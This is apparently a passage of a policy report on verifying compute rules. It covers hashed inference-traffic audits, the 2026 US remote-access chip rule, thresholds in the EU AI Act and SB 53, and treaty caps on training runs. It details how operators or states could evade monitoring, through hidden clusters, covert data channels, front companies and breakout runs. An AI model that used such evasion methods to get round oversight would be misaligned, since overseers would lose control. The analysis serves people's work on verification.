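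For example, a request to a chatbot would travel along a cable into a pod of a few hundred chips, and the answer would come back the same way. A glass splitter would copy the light in the cable to a tap, a simple device that nobody can reprogram. The tap would hash the traffic without interpreting it, and only the hashes would go to the inspectors. The owner would keep the traffic and a manifest listing which job each part belonged to.

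Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. The set contains at least three separate systems, including one the owner trusts, one the inspectors trust and one a third party trusts. Each system reruns the request on the declared model and compares its answer with the recorded one. Tiny rounding differences can change the answer, so the owner also has to record details such as how many requests the chips processed together. A result leaves the isolated computers only if the systems agree, and it normally reveals only that the chosen hashes passed. If the owner can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check.

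A secret job is of little use unless its results get out, so showing that declared jobs explain everything that leaves the pod through its cable can help exclude other jobs. The sampling formula applies again, with *f* now the share of requests that break the rules. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. About 11,000 checks that found no violations would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the requests were forbidden. That could still be nearly 5 million requests a day. The result would be reassuring for a rule against mass disinformation, but much less so for a rule against helping someone design a pathogen.

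The owner might also try to get results out by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks that limiting these hidden channels to less than kilobits per second is much more achievable than closing them completely. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry 125 characters of text every second, which is plenty for someone who only wants answers from a secret model. He lists as an open question how much covert work such a channel would allow.

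Training is harder to monitor than answering requests, because the chips in a large run exchange enormous amounts of data with one another. Inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its internal links, which are much faster than its external ones. They could also fill the machines' memory with random data, which would overwrite any hidden program, and then test whether the machines can return that data.

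Honest owners will sometimes fail checks too. If a technical fault spoils one check in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks is 26%. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but that cheats would have less to fear if they could blame faults. He wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

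### What engineers have built

Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and hopes critics will find its faults before anyone builds the system. Several of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse uses 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. Researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic at high speed. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces the calculations of a small language model, though he hasn't optimised the software for speed. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping memory.

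The missing parts would have to withstand a hostile government. When he wrote the draft, nobody had built the traffic-cleaning device as a simple fixed circuit, which a treaty would probably require. As far as he knew, nobody had shown that response times can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Engineers also had yet to test whether devices can reliably check one another when none is assumed to be trustworthy, and whether splitters work at the speeds of the internal links.

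Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the whole field. They expect that cheats could get around both the chip-based and the sensor-based methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially. For step 4 of Shavit's scheme, they cite limited experiments in which simple tests exposed some kinds of forged transcript, but new forgeries may defeat those tests. The arithmetic of sampling is sound, but it depends on a check that always recognises a violation, and engineers don't yet have one that they have tested against a determined state.

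### Four rules and what they need

How much of this machinery a rule needs depends on what it forbids, and where.

| Goal | What must be true | Chips that need a full account |
|---|---|---|
| A developer evaluated a model as stated | The stated test on the stated model gave the stated result | None |
| A customer's job was inference, meaning that it ran a trained model | That job didn't train a model | None |
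| No training at a named site | No job at the site was training | Every chip at the site, including unlisted racks |
| No training of a banned type by a named company | No job the company ran anywhere was of that type | Every chip the company owns or rents, including hidden ones |

A regulator can check an evaluation without knowing about the developer's other work. But the developer might have run the test 20 times and reported only the best result, and to prove it hadn't, it would have to account for all its chips. The regulator can avoid this by running the test itself on an isolated cluster. It also has to confirm that customers get the same model it tested.

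If the customer promises to run only inference, the cloud provider has to account for every hour the customer rented. The provider billed for those hours, so it has a short, complete list of them. Power readings may be enough to tell inference from training. But an inference job can still contribute to training, because developers use one model's answers as training data for another. To prevent that, the provider has to know where the answers go.

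To check compliance with the ban at a named site, inspectors need compute accounting and a search of the building. Power readings could also help, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to enforce a ban on a particular type of training.

The ban on a company's training is the hardest of the four. Inspectors have to examine data and code to recognise the banned type of training. Cankaya suggests that AI models inside the isolated room could do this, but he doesn't know how well they would resist attempts to deceive them. Even if inspectors could account perfectly for the company's declared chips, the company could still train the model on undeclared chips.

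### If there are other chips

Cankaya's design doesn't address those other chips. A reader objected that the design fails if a government and its companies can build data centres without the inspectors knowing, and Cankaya agreed. He said the problem is very important and comes before the one he is trying to solve, but he treats it as out of scope. The solutions seem to him more political than technical.

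His system could still be worth having. Suppose a state has 100,000 declared chips and *N* hidden ones. Without monitoring, it could use 100,000 + *N* chips for a forbidden job. If inspectors can account for all but 1% of the declared chips' time, it could use the equivalent of about 1,000 + *N*. That is a large improvement if *N* is 500 and a minor one if *N* is 200,000. In either case, monitoring makes cheating more expensive, because the state has to buy, power and staff a separate data centre in secret instead of using its ordinary ones for a few weeks.

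*N* doesn't matter for the licence in Malaysia, because a full account of the 1,000 listed chips would show whether the company complied. Shavit hopes that such proof could let the United States and China agree on permitted uses for chips that export controls would otherwise block. However, a country that receives monitored chips for its hospitals could move its unmonitored chips from hospital work to military work without breaking the licence.

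## What happens when a national rule or a company pledge sets a size threshold?

The licence for the company in Malaysia covers 1,000 chips that both sides can list. Many other rules apply only above a certain size, for example to data centres that rent out more than a set amount of computing power, or to developers that train a model with more than a set number of FLOP. Showing that a company is below such a threshold requires proof of an upper bound, even if the rule would otherwise need only positive proofs. If an operator needs a licence once it rents 758 chips to Chinese companies, contracts for 800 chips prove that it needs one, but contracts for 700 don't prove that it is exempt, because it may have other contracts.

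### Renting chips to Chinese companies

For years, American export controls did not cover rented computing power. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that a company selling computing time wasn't exporting anything, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips could therefore rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links these rentals to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

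In November 2026 BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Under this rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau, China or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, as well as subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had already confirmed in May that its controls on direct exports also cover such subsidiaries.

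BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November. It filed the text for public inspection the next day, and the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served these companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

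Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure of a chip's speed that BIS adopted in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The score is a chip's theoretical maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. One multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs sixteen-bit operations half as fast, which gives the same score. Multiplying by the bit length therefore removes much of the ambiguity about precision that affects H100-equivalents.

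Aggregate TPP is the sum of every chip's TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824 and 758 total 12,000,656, which crosses the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough to cross it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as notably low.

Because TPP is a rate, the rule doesn't limit how long covered companies use the chips. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ total operations in about 380 days.

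### What an operator below the line must show

The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies get, not to the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s can stay below it if no more than 757 of them go to covered companies. The operator knows how many chips it has and how many each customer rents, but it may not know who owns each customer.

An operator can calculate the most computing power that covered companies could be getting from it. If *C* is its total computing power and *V* is the part that is idle or goes to customers it has verified as outside the rule, covered companies get at most *C* − *V*. An operator with 10,000 H100s has to account for 9,243 of them, or 92%, in this way. One with 100,000 has to account for 99.2%. An operator with only 700 chips knows it is below the threshold without checking who owns its customers, as long as its site isn't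 part of a larger cluster.

Sites count together if they are "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites with physical or digital connections that make them work as a single pool. An operator can check its own sites, since it built the network, but it is harder for it to know what a customer has connected. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and join them over the internet, giving it 7,000 chips. If they worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 41 days. BIS might treat the ten sites as linked, but each operator would see only a customer with 700 chips, and nobody in the chain would have a full list of the sites.

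Ownership causes the other difficulty. The operator needs to find out whether a customer that looks Singaporean has a Chinese parent. It doesn't need to find out whether two Chinese customers at the same site share a parent, because they count together even if they are unrelated. The exporter must get enough information about the data centre's customer checks to show whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also applies when a customer from elsewhere trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. To rule that out, the operator needs to know about its customers' own customers, and sometimes about the jobs running on its chips.

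A licence can become necessary after delivery. If an operator raises its Chinese customers' allocation from 600 H100s to 800, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. This rule covers chips already delivered, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter shipping without a licence must warn the recipient about the rule. Customer checks therefore have to continue for as long as the chips are in use.

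The rule has an exception for systems that recommend products or content to users, such as those used by online shops. No licence is needed if the computing power serves only such systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The first condition covers everything those chips do, so proving it would take compute accounting for every chip under the exception.

### How the law manages without proof

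BIS makes the duty to get a licence depend on "knowledge" and doesn't require a mathematical bound from anyone. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the definition covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. Under the new rule, an exporter is also presumed to know that the use is forbidden if a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, according to WilmerHale and Holland & Knight. National Law Review describes the missing information as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

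Under this rule, an exporter that can't identify a tenth of a data centre's customers can't treat them as innocent just because nobody has shown otherwise. In effect, the law adds the unknown part to the forbidden part, as the subtraction *C* − *V* does. An operator can still deceive the exporter with a front company whose papers look complete, so the rule works best against operators that are careless or reluctant to ask who their customers are.

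BIS can then subpoena records, and a wilful violation of export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A 2023 rule requires a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now maintains that this always included chips in a data centre where such a company used more than half the computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke that rule to disclose it voluntarily. Many companies had read the rule differently, so the disclosures could reveal a good deal about past rentals that no inspector found.

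The threshold's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over rented computing, and that the bill has not become law. If a court ruled that BIS needed that power and didn't have it, the threshold would lose its force even if operators could count accurately.

### Other lines, and who has to count

Besides this rule, there are several other thresholds, some of which are no longer in force. The conversions below use the H100's rated speed, and those for training assume 40% utilisation.

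| Rule | Threshold | In H100s | Who counts what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule (2026) | 12 million TPP for covered customers | 758 | Exporters and operators count what covered companies can use |
| US executive order (2023, revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre | About 50,000 to 100,000 | The owner counts its cluster and reports it |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, rescinded) | 790 million TPP per country | About 50,000 | BIS adds up the exports it has licensed |
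| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for one model | About 290,000 for a day | The developer adds up the model's training |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP for one model | About 2.9 million for a day | The developer adds up the model's training |

The range in the executive order's row is wide because the order gave no bit length. Owners above the threshold had to report where each large cluster was and how powerful it was, but they didn't have to prove that they had no others. Owners below it didn't have to file anything, so the government couldn't distinguish a company with 40,000 chips from one that had 150,000 and didn't report them. The definition also covered only machines in a single data centre, so an owner could have stayed under the threshold by dividing a cluster between two. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which let officials subpoena records and punished wilful refusal with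 a fine of up to $10,000 (less than half the price of one H100) or a year in prison.

The Diffusion Rule's country allocations needed much less proof than their size suggests. The Biden administration published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in January 2025. For most countries, it set a quota on the advanced chips that sellers could export there over a given period, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to deduct each licence it approved from the receiving country's quota. It could do this from its own files, which are complete, without finding out how many chips the country held.

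Like location checks, the quota did not limit a country's total, because it left out smuggled chips and other suppliers' chips. It also left out small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts the small-order exception at 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. One owner with 30 front companies could have received more chips through the exception than the country's whole quota allowed. BIS would have had to look for common owners, just as operators must today. Nobody learned how well this would work, because BIS never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally removed it.

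The European and Californian laws apply to individual models, so their domain is smaller. A developer has to add up the computing that went into one model, and it needs a complete history of that model to prove that the total stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act's total includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data as well as the main run. Suppose a developer correctly reports a main run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but used another 4 × 10²⁴ on a rented cluster to generate data. The model's total is then 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. Checking compliance for even one known model can therefore depend on chips the regulator doesn't know about.

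Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. It can also impose the extra duties on a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities warrant them, so a developer that hides part of the training could still face them. A model that seems too good for its declared computing power is only weak evidence that the developer understated the total, because developers keep finding ways to train good models with fewer operations.

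SB 53's main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers that pass both 10²⁶ FLOP and a second threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a regulator may have to look into common ownership here too. The law relies on the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and on employees who come forward. It doesn't require an independent audit.

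Employees can supply evidence that meters and lists can't, because anyone who worked on an undeclared run knows it took place. One credible witness can be enough to start a search. But SB 53's special protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who runs a cluster may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act. If no one comes forward, a regulator still can't conclude much, since there may be no hidden run, or the people who know about it may be loyal or afraid.

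A fine deters a rational company only if

probability of discovery × fine > gain from hiding

With a 10% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of a training run on this scale. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so the expected cost for a company with a turnover of €10 billion could reach €30 million. But the gain from hiding is modest under both laws. A developer that admits to crossing the threshold has to write documents, assess risks and report incidents, but it may continue training. If it can keep the model by admitting to it, it has little reason to build a secret cluster. A ban on training above a threshold would give developers a much stronger reason to hide, and penalties of this size wouldn't be enough to deter them.

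### Rules about shares

Some rules set a percentage, which takes two figures to check. A maximum share and a minimum share need opposite kinds of proof.

The Diffusion Rule had several maximum shares. An operator with its broadest approval could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and a list of allies. The text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations, counts the chips of parent companies and subsidiaries too. If *A* is the computing power abroad and *B* is the power in the permitted countries, the rule is

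*A* / (*A* + *B*) ≤ 25%, or *A* ≤ *B* / 3

An operator can prove that *B*, its number of chips at home, is at least 30,000 by showing an inspector 30,000 chips. It must also prove that *A*, its number of chips abroad, is no more than 10,000, which requires an upper bound that counts any undeclared chips there. Those chips could break the rule, whereas undeclared chips at home would only make the true share abroad smaller.

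BIS now reads a test of "more than half the computing power" into its 2023 rule. This test is easier to apply because the total is the capacity of a known data centre. Proving that verified customers from outside China use at least half of that capacity is enough to show that no Chinese company uses more than half. Nvidia reportedly has its own 51% condition for data-centre operators, and checking it also requires knowing both the share and the total.

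When a rule concerns sales, the seller's own books can supply both figures. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to 50% of shipments of the same chip to American customers. A seller that ships 200,000 to American customers can ship up to 100,000 to China and Macau. An auditor can check this without searching for anything, but chips smuggled to China can also raise the limit. If an American buyer smuggles 10,000 of its chips there, they still count as American sales and allow the seller to ship another 5,000 lawfully.

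A company's pledge can also set a minimum instead of a maximum, such as the share of its computing power it will devote to one purpose. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. To prove that it kept the promise, it would have to show how much the research team received, which requires only evidence of what was provided. It would also have to show that the total it had secured was no larger than claimed, because an undeclared contract would make the real share smaller.

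The July 2023 cutoff makes the total easier to check. If OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by then, it had promised the team the use of 10,000, and later purchases wouldn't change that. But "secured" could mean chips already running or chips that a cloud company had agreed to supply. Kahn (2024), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the company never made clear how to calculate the figure. Members of the team didn't know whether they should get 20% each year or 5%. According to his sources, OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to 20%. The team knew how little computing power it had, so its members could report a shortfall without an audit of the whole company. An outsider would have needed much more information to confirm that OpenAI had kept its promise.

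### Slowing down together

Companies have also discussed limiting the pace of AI development as a whole. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it moves, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match that commitment.

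Embedded evaluators are well placed to check a known company. If a developer promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP for a year, evaluators with access to its job schedules can see which runs are under way. They can use the methods of compute accounting without most of the cryptography, because the company has already agreed to let them in. They can also look for computing power missing from the schedules. Finishing a run of that size within a year would take roughly 80,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Renting that many chips leaves invoices and bank payments, and employees know about it. The company could try to put the contract in an affiliate's name, so evaluators would also need the right to examine the affiliate's accounts.

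That may be enough if the promise is unconditional, because a company that will slow down regardless of what others do has to prove facts only about itself. Most proposals for pacing depend, explicitly or not, on rivals slowing down too, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival it considers less careful. The company will therefore want to know that its rivals have slowed down.

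Anthropic's evaluators can't tell it how large a model OpenAI is training. If OpenAI's evaluators may share their findings, each company can get reasonable assurance about the other. A third developer that doesn't let evaluators in could be training a model of any size its chips allow, and even perfect accounts from the other two companies wouldn't show how large it is. Its rivals would have to rely on reports of chip purchases, satellite images of data centres and the models it releases, though a released model comes too late to help because the training run has already finished.

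The companies could accept this risk for a short or mild slowdown. If they all delay a release by two months for testing, a cheat gains at most two months. A three-year halt to large training runs could give a cheat a lead that the others can't close, so they would want much stronger assurance before it began. They would also want that assurance about developers in China, where American evaluators have no right to enter data centres and many of the chips come from Huawei.

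## What must an international limit on training or computing power rule out?

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Each declares a million H100s, and inspectors confirm that none of those chips took part in a forbidden run. If one government also has 5,000 H100s in an undeclared building, it could reach the limit in about 58 days at 40% utilisation and then exceed it, even though the inspectors' reports were accurate.

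Like the companies that discussed slowing down together, states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, as Baker and colleagues point out. A state that limits itself alone might not be any safer either. If the danger is an AI system that escapes human control and causes damage worldwide, the state still faces that danger from its rival's system, and it has weakened its own industry.

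In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer a deal that both keep. Verification can make the deal possible because it lets each state make its restraint depend on evidence that the other is complying.

Suspicion could wreck an agreement even if nobody cheats. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Artificial superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. An honest state therefore needs a way to show that it has no hidden chips, as well as to check its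 rival.

Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips is not enough, even though they will soon far outnumber the old ones, because the risk depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not their share of the world's total. The 5,000 hidden H100s would finish their run in 58 days whether the world had 20 million other chips or 200 million. The search must also extend beyond the two countries, since a third country could host the chips and rent them to either side.

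### Four tasks and three problems

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four tasks. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company declares a run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP at a site in Texas.

1. Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate, for instance by rerunning parts of the training.
2. They check that the declared run meets the rules. Here they add up its FLOP, but another treaty might require a safety test of the finished model.
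3. They check that the Texas site and the company's other known sites had no undeclared uses, which takes compute accounting.
4. They check that the company has no hidden sites, and no unlisted racks at known ones.

If inspectors complete all four tasks, they can conclude that the company did not break the rule on a large scale. But a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching any violation on declared chips and a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, they have only about a 30% chance of catching a cheat who can afford a secret data centre.

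Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three problems, according to where the chips are and how they got there.

| Problem | What counts as success | Matching tasks in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from monitoring | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Accurate declarations, compliant uses, no undeclared uses at known sites |
| Uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips that could contribute to a violation go to monitored facilities | No hidden sites |
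| Hidden capacity | Inspectors find all existing chips above the threshold and bring them under monitoring | No hidden sites |

Their version is less detailed about declared chips, but it separates two ways in which a hidden cluster can arise. A state may hide chips that it already owns when the agreement starts, or it may divert new ones later. Its hidden stock after some years is

*H* = *H*₀ + *A* − *R*

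where *H*₀ is what it hid at the start, *A* is what it has acquired outside monitoring since then, and *R* is what has broken down or gone out of use. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, *A* is zero and the hidden stock can only shrink. They then have to solve the problem of hidden capacity once, when the agreement begins. If they can't track new chips, even a perfect search in the first year would soon be out of date.

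Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight publications on international agreements and found that these focused most on escape from monitoring. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would put special verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides trust, but neither measure would reveal a hidden cluster.

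### Limits on runs, stocks and clusters

People use "compute cap" for several rules that require different proof. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres. A run may be unauthorised because it used too many FLOP, and a data centre because it has too much computing power or too fast a network. A cap on all the computing power a state owns and a complete halt to training are two further kinds of rule.

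| Limit | What inspectors check at known sites | Hidden chips that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-run limit | Declarations are accurate, runs meet the rules, and no job is missing | Enough to exceed the FLOP limit in the time available |
| Cap on total stock | The number and type of chips | More than the cap minus the declared total |
| Cap on connected cluster size | The number of chips and the connections between them | One cluster larger than the cap |
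| Full halt to training | The chips are off, or none of them is training | Any, unless the agreement sets a minimum |

A limit on training runs requires all four of Baker and colleagues' tasks, but they describe a way to reduce the work if the rule covers only training. Instead of confirming every detail of what the other chips did, inspectors can separate training from other uses, for example by having the owner wire chips into small groups with slow connections between them. These groups can answer users' questions but are impractical for large-scale training.

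Once the parties have declared the chips they own, checking a cap on total stock requires only a search for undeclared ones. This is simpler than checking a training-run limit, but not necessarily easier. Under a cap of 10,000 chips, a state that declares 9,000 would have to hide at least 1,001 more to break the rule, while a state that declares 10,000 would have to hide only one. No inspector can rule out a single hidden chip, so the parties would have to agree on how large an excess matters.

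Under a cap of 10,000 chips per cluster, a state could own a million chips if it kept them in at least a hundred separate clusters. Inspectors would have to examine the cables at known sites and look for hidden clusters above 10,000 chips, but they could ignore smaller ones. This makes the search easier, but the cap slows training without forbidding any particular run. Ten thousand H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290.

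A cap on chip stocks can address a danger that a limit on training runs leaves open. A state that obeys a run limit of 10²⁷ FLOP may still own a million monitored H100s. If it expels the inspectors and uses all the chips for one training run, it can pass the limit in 29 days. Scher and colleagues call this a breakout. Their draft treaty would let its governing council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no state could build up enough of them to break out quickly.

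A full halt would be easier to check on declared chips if their owners switched them off, because inspectors wouldn't have to work out what any job was doing. Scher and colleagues would require owners to do this wherever inspectors can't otherwise be confident that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work. But switching the chips off would deprive people of the AI services they provide. If the chips kept running existing models, inspectors would have to make sure that none of the chips was training a new one.

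A workable halt needs a size below which inspectors don't look. Taken literally, a full halt would forbid even a student from training a tiny model on a laptop, which nobody could verify or would have much reason to check. Even Scher and colleagues, who want to stop progress towards superintelligence for decades if necessary, would leave training runs below 10²² FLOP free of approval and monitoring.

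### The thresholds in four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numbers from the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Limit on hardware or speed |
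|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The strictest ban covers training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the most permissive covers only those above 10²⁷, a threshold a thousand times as high. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a ban above 10²⁷ would have allowed runs a hundred times as large. A ban above 10²⁴ would have forbidden models that already existed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

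Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level of existing models. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so they wanted a margin for error and for improvements in algorithms.

The draft treaty also limits further training of existing models, which matters a good deal for hidden clusters. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of them, and a treaty can't recall those copies. The draft therefore bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, a tenth of the limit for a new one.

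The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed this threshold by accident. A company may have a much larger cluster if it accepts monitoring, so the rule doesn't cap cluster size.

Miotti and colleagues' upper speed limit corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's to about 100,000, at the H100's rated speed for sixteen-bit arithmetic. If both are read as caps on one connected cluster, they protect the same training limit to very different degrees. At 40% utilisation, a cluster would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at Miotti and colleagues' speed limit, but about nine and a half months at Aguirre's.

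### From a FLOP limit to a number of chips

A training limit doesn't tell inspectors how large a hidden cluster they need to look for. They can work it out from

chips = FLOP limit / (useful FLOP/s per chip × seconds)

An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s in training, which is 40% of its rated sixteen-bit speed. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one H100 can contribute 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so about 320 chips would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for other limits and longer runs.

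| Limit | 90 days | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 32 H100s | 8 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 H100s | 79 | 26 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 H100s | 790 | 260 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 H100s | 79,000 | 26,000 |

To enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP over 90 days, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 320,000 H100s. With a limit of 10²⁴, they would have to find clusters of about 320. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the larger cluster costs about $10 billion, which only governments and the largest companies could afford, while the smaller costs about $10 million, which a rich individual could afford. If all the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted were H100s, the larger cluster would hold 1 in 63 of them and the smaller would hold 1 in 63,000. The larger cluster would draw roughly 320 megawatts and the smaller about a third of a megawatt, and small sites are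 much harder to find.

How hard a compute cap is to verify therefore depends mainly on the threshold and on how much time a cheat has. Under two otherwise identical treaties, inspectors could have to search for a site that uses a lot of electricity in one case and for a few racks of servers in the other.

A low threshold also makes declared chips harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that evasion stays manageable as thresholds fall, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. That seems too optimistic if the monitoring relies on compute accounting. In a fleet of a million chips, a 5% gap in the accounts could hide far less computing power than a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs, but more than 150 times what a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to cut the power, which would work but would also stop the chips' useful work.

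Baker and colleagues designed their framework for training runs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP is near the bottom of that range, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below it. Whether their work is evidence that states could verify a training limit therefore depends on where the limit is set.

### How much time a cheat has

The right column of the table depends on how long a hidden cluster could run before somebody found it. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to discover a violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to rule out clusters of 320 H100s if they could reliably find a hidden site within 90 days, or clusters of 26 if a site could stay hidden for three years. Smaller sites are also likely to stay hidden for longer.

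A three-year training run makes little sense for a company today, because rivals would have better models long before it finished. But a government planning to cheat on an international agreement could find such a run attractive if it expected the agreement to hold its rivals back.

How much computing a cluster at the 16-H100 threshold can do depends on how long it runs. Sixteen H100s do 16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, so they need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get two years for the same cluster because they assume eight-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's rated speed, and 50% utilisation instead of 40%. Under their assumptions, a 90-day run would need about 130 H100s instead of 320.

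They describe training up to the limit on such a cluster as somewhat impractical. That is fair for a treaty lasting a year or two, but theirs might last for decades. Eight H100s that kept working for ten years could pass 10²⁴ FLOP, and their owner wouldn't have to declare them. The run would be illegal, but no routine inspection would catch it. The draft allows the treaty's technical body to lower the threshold for declaring clusters, and its commentary mentions eight H100s as a possible new figure, but that would only double the time a cheater needed.

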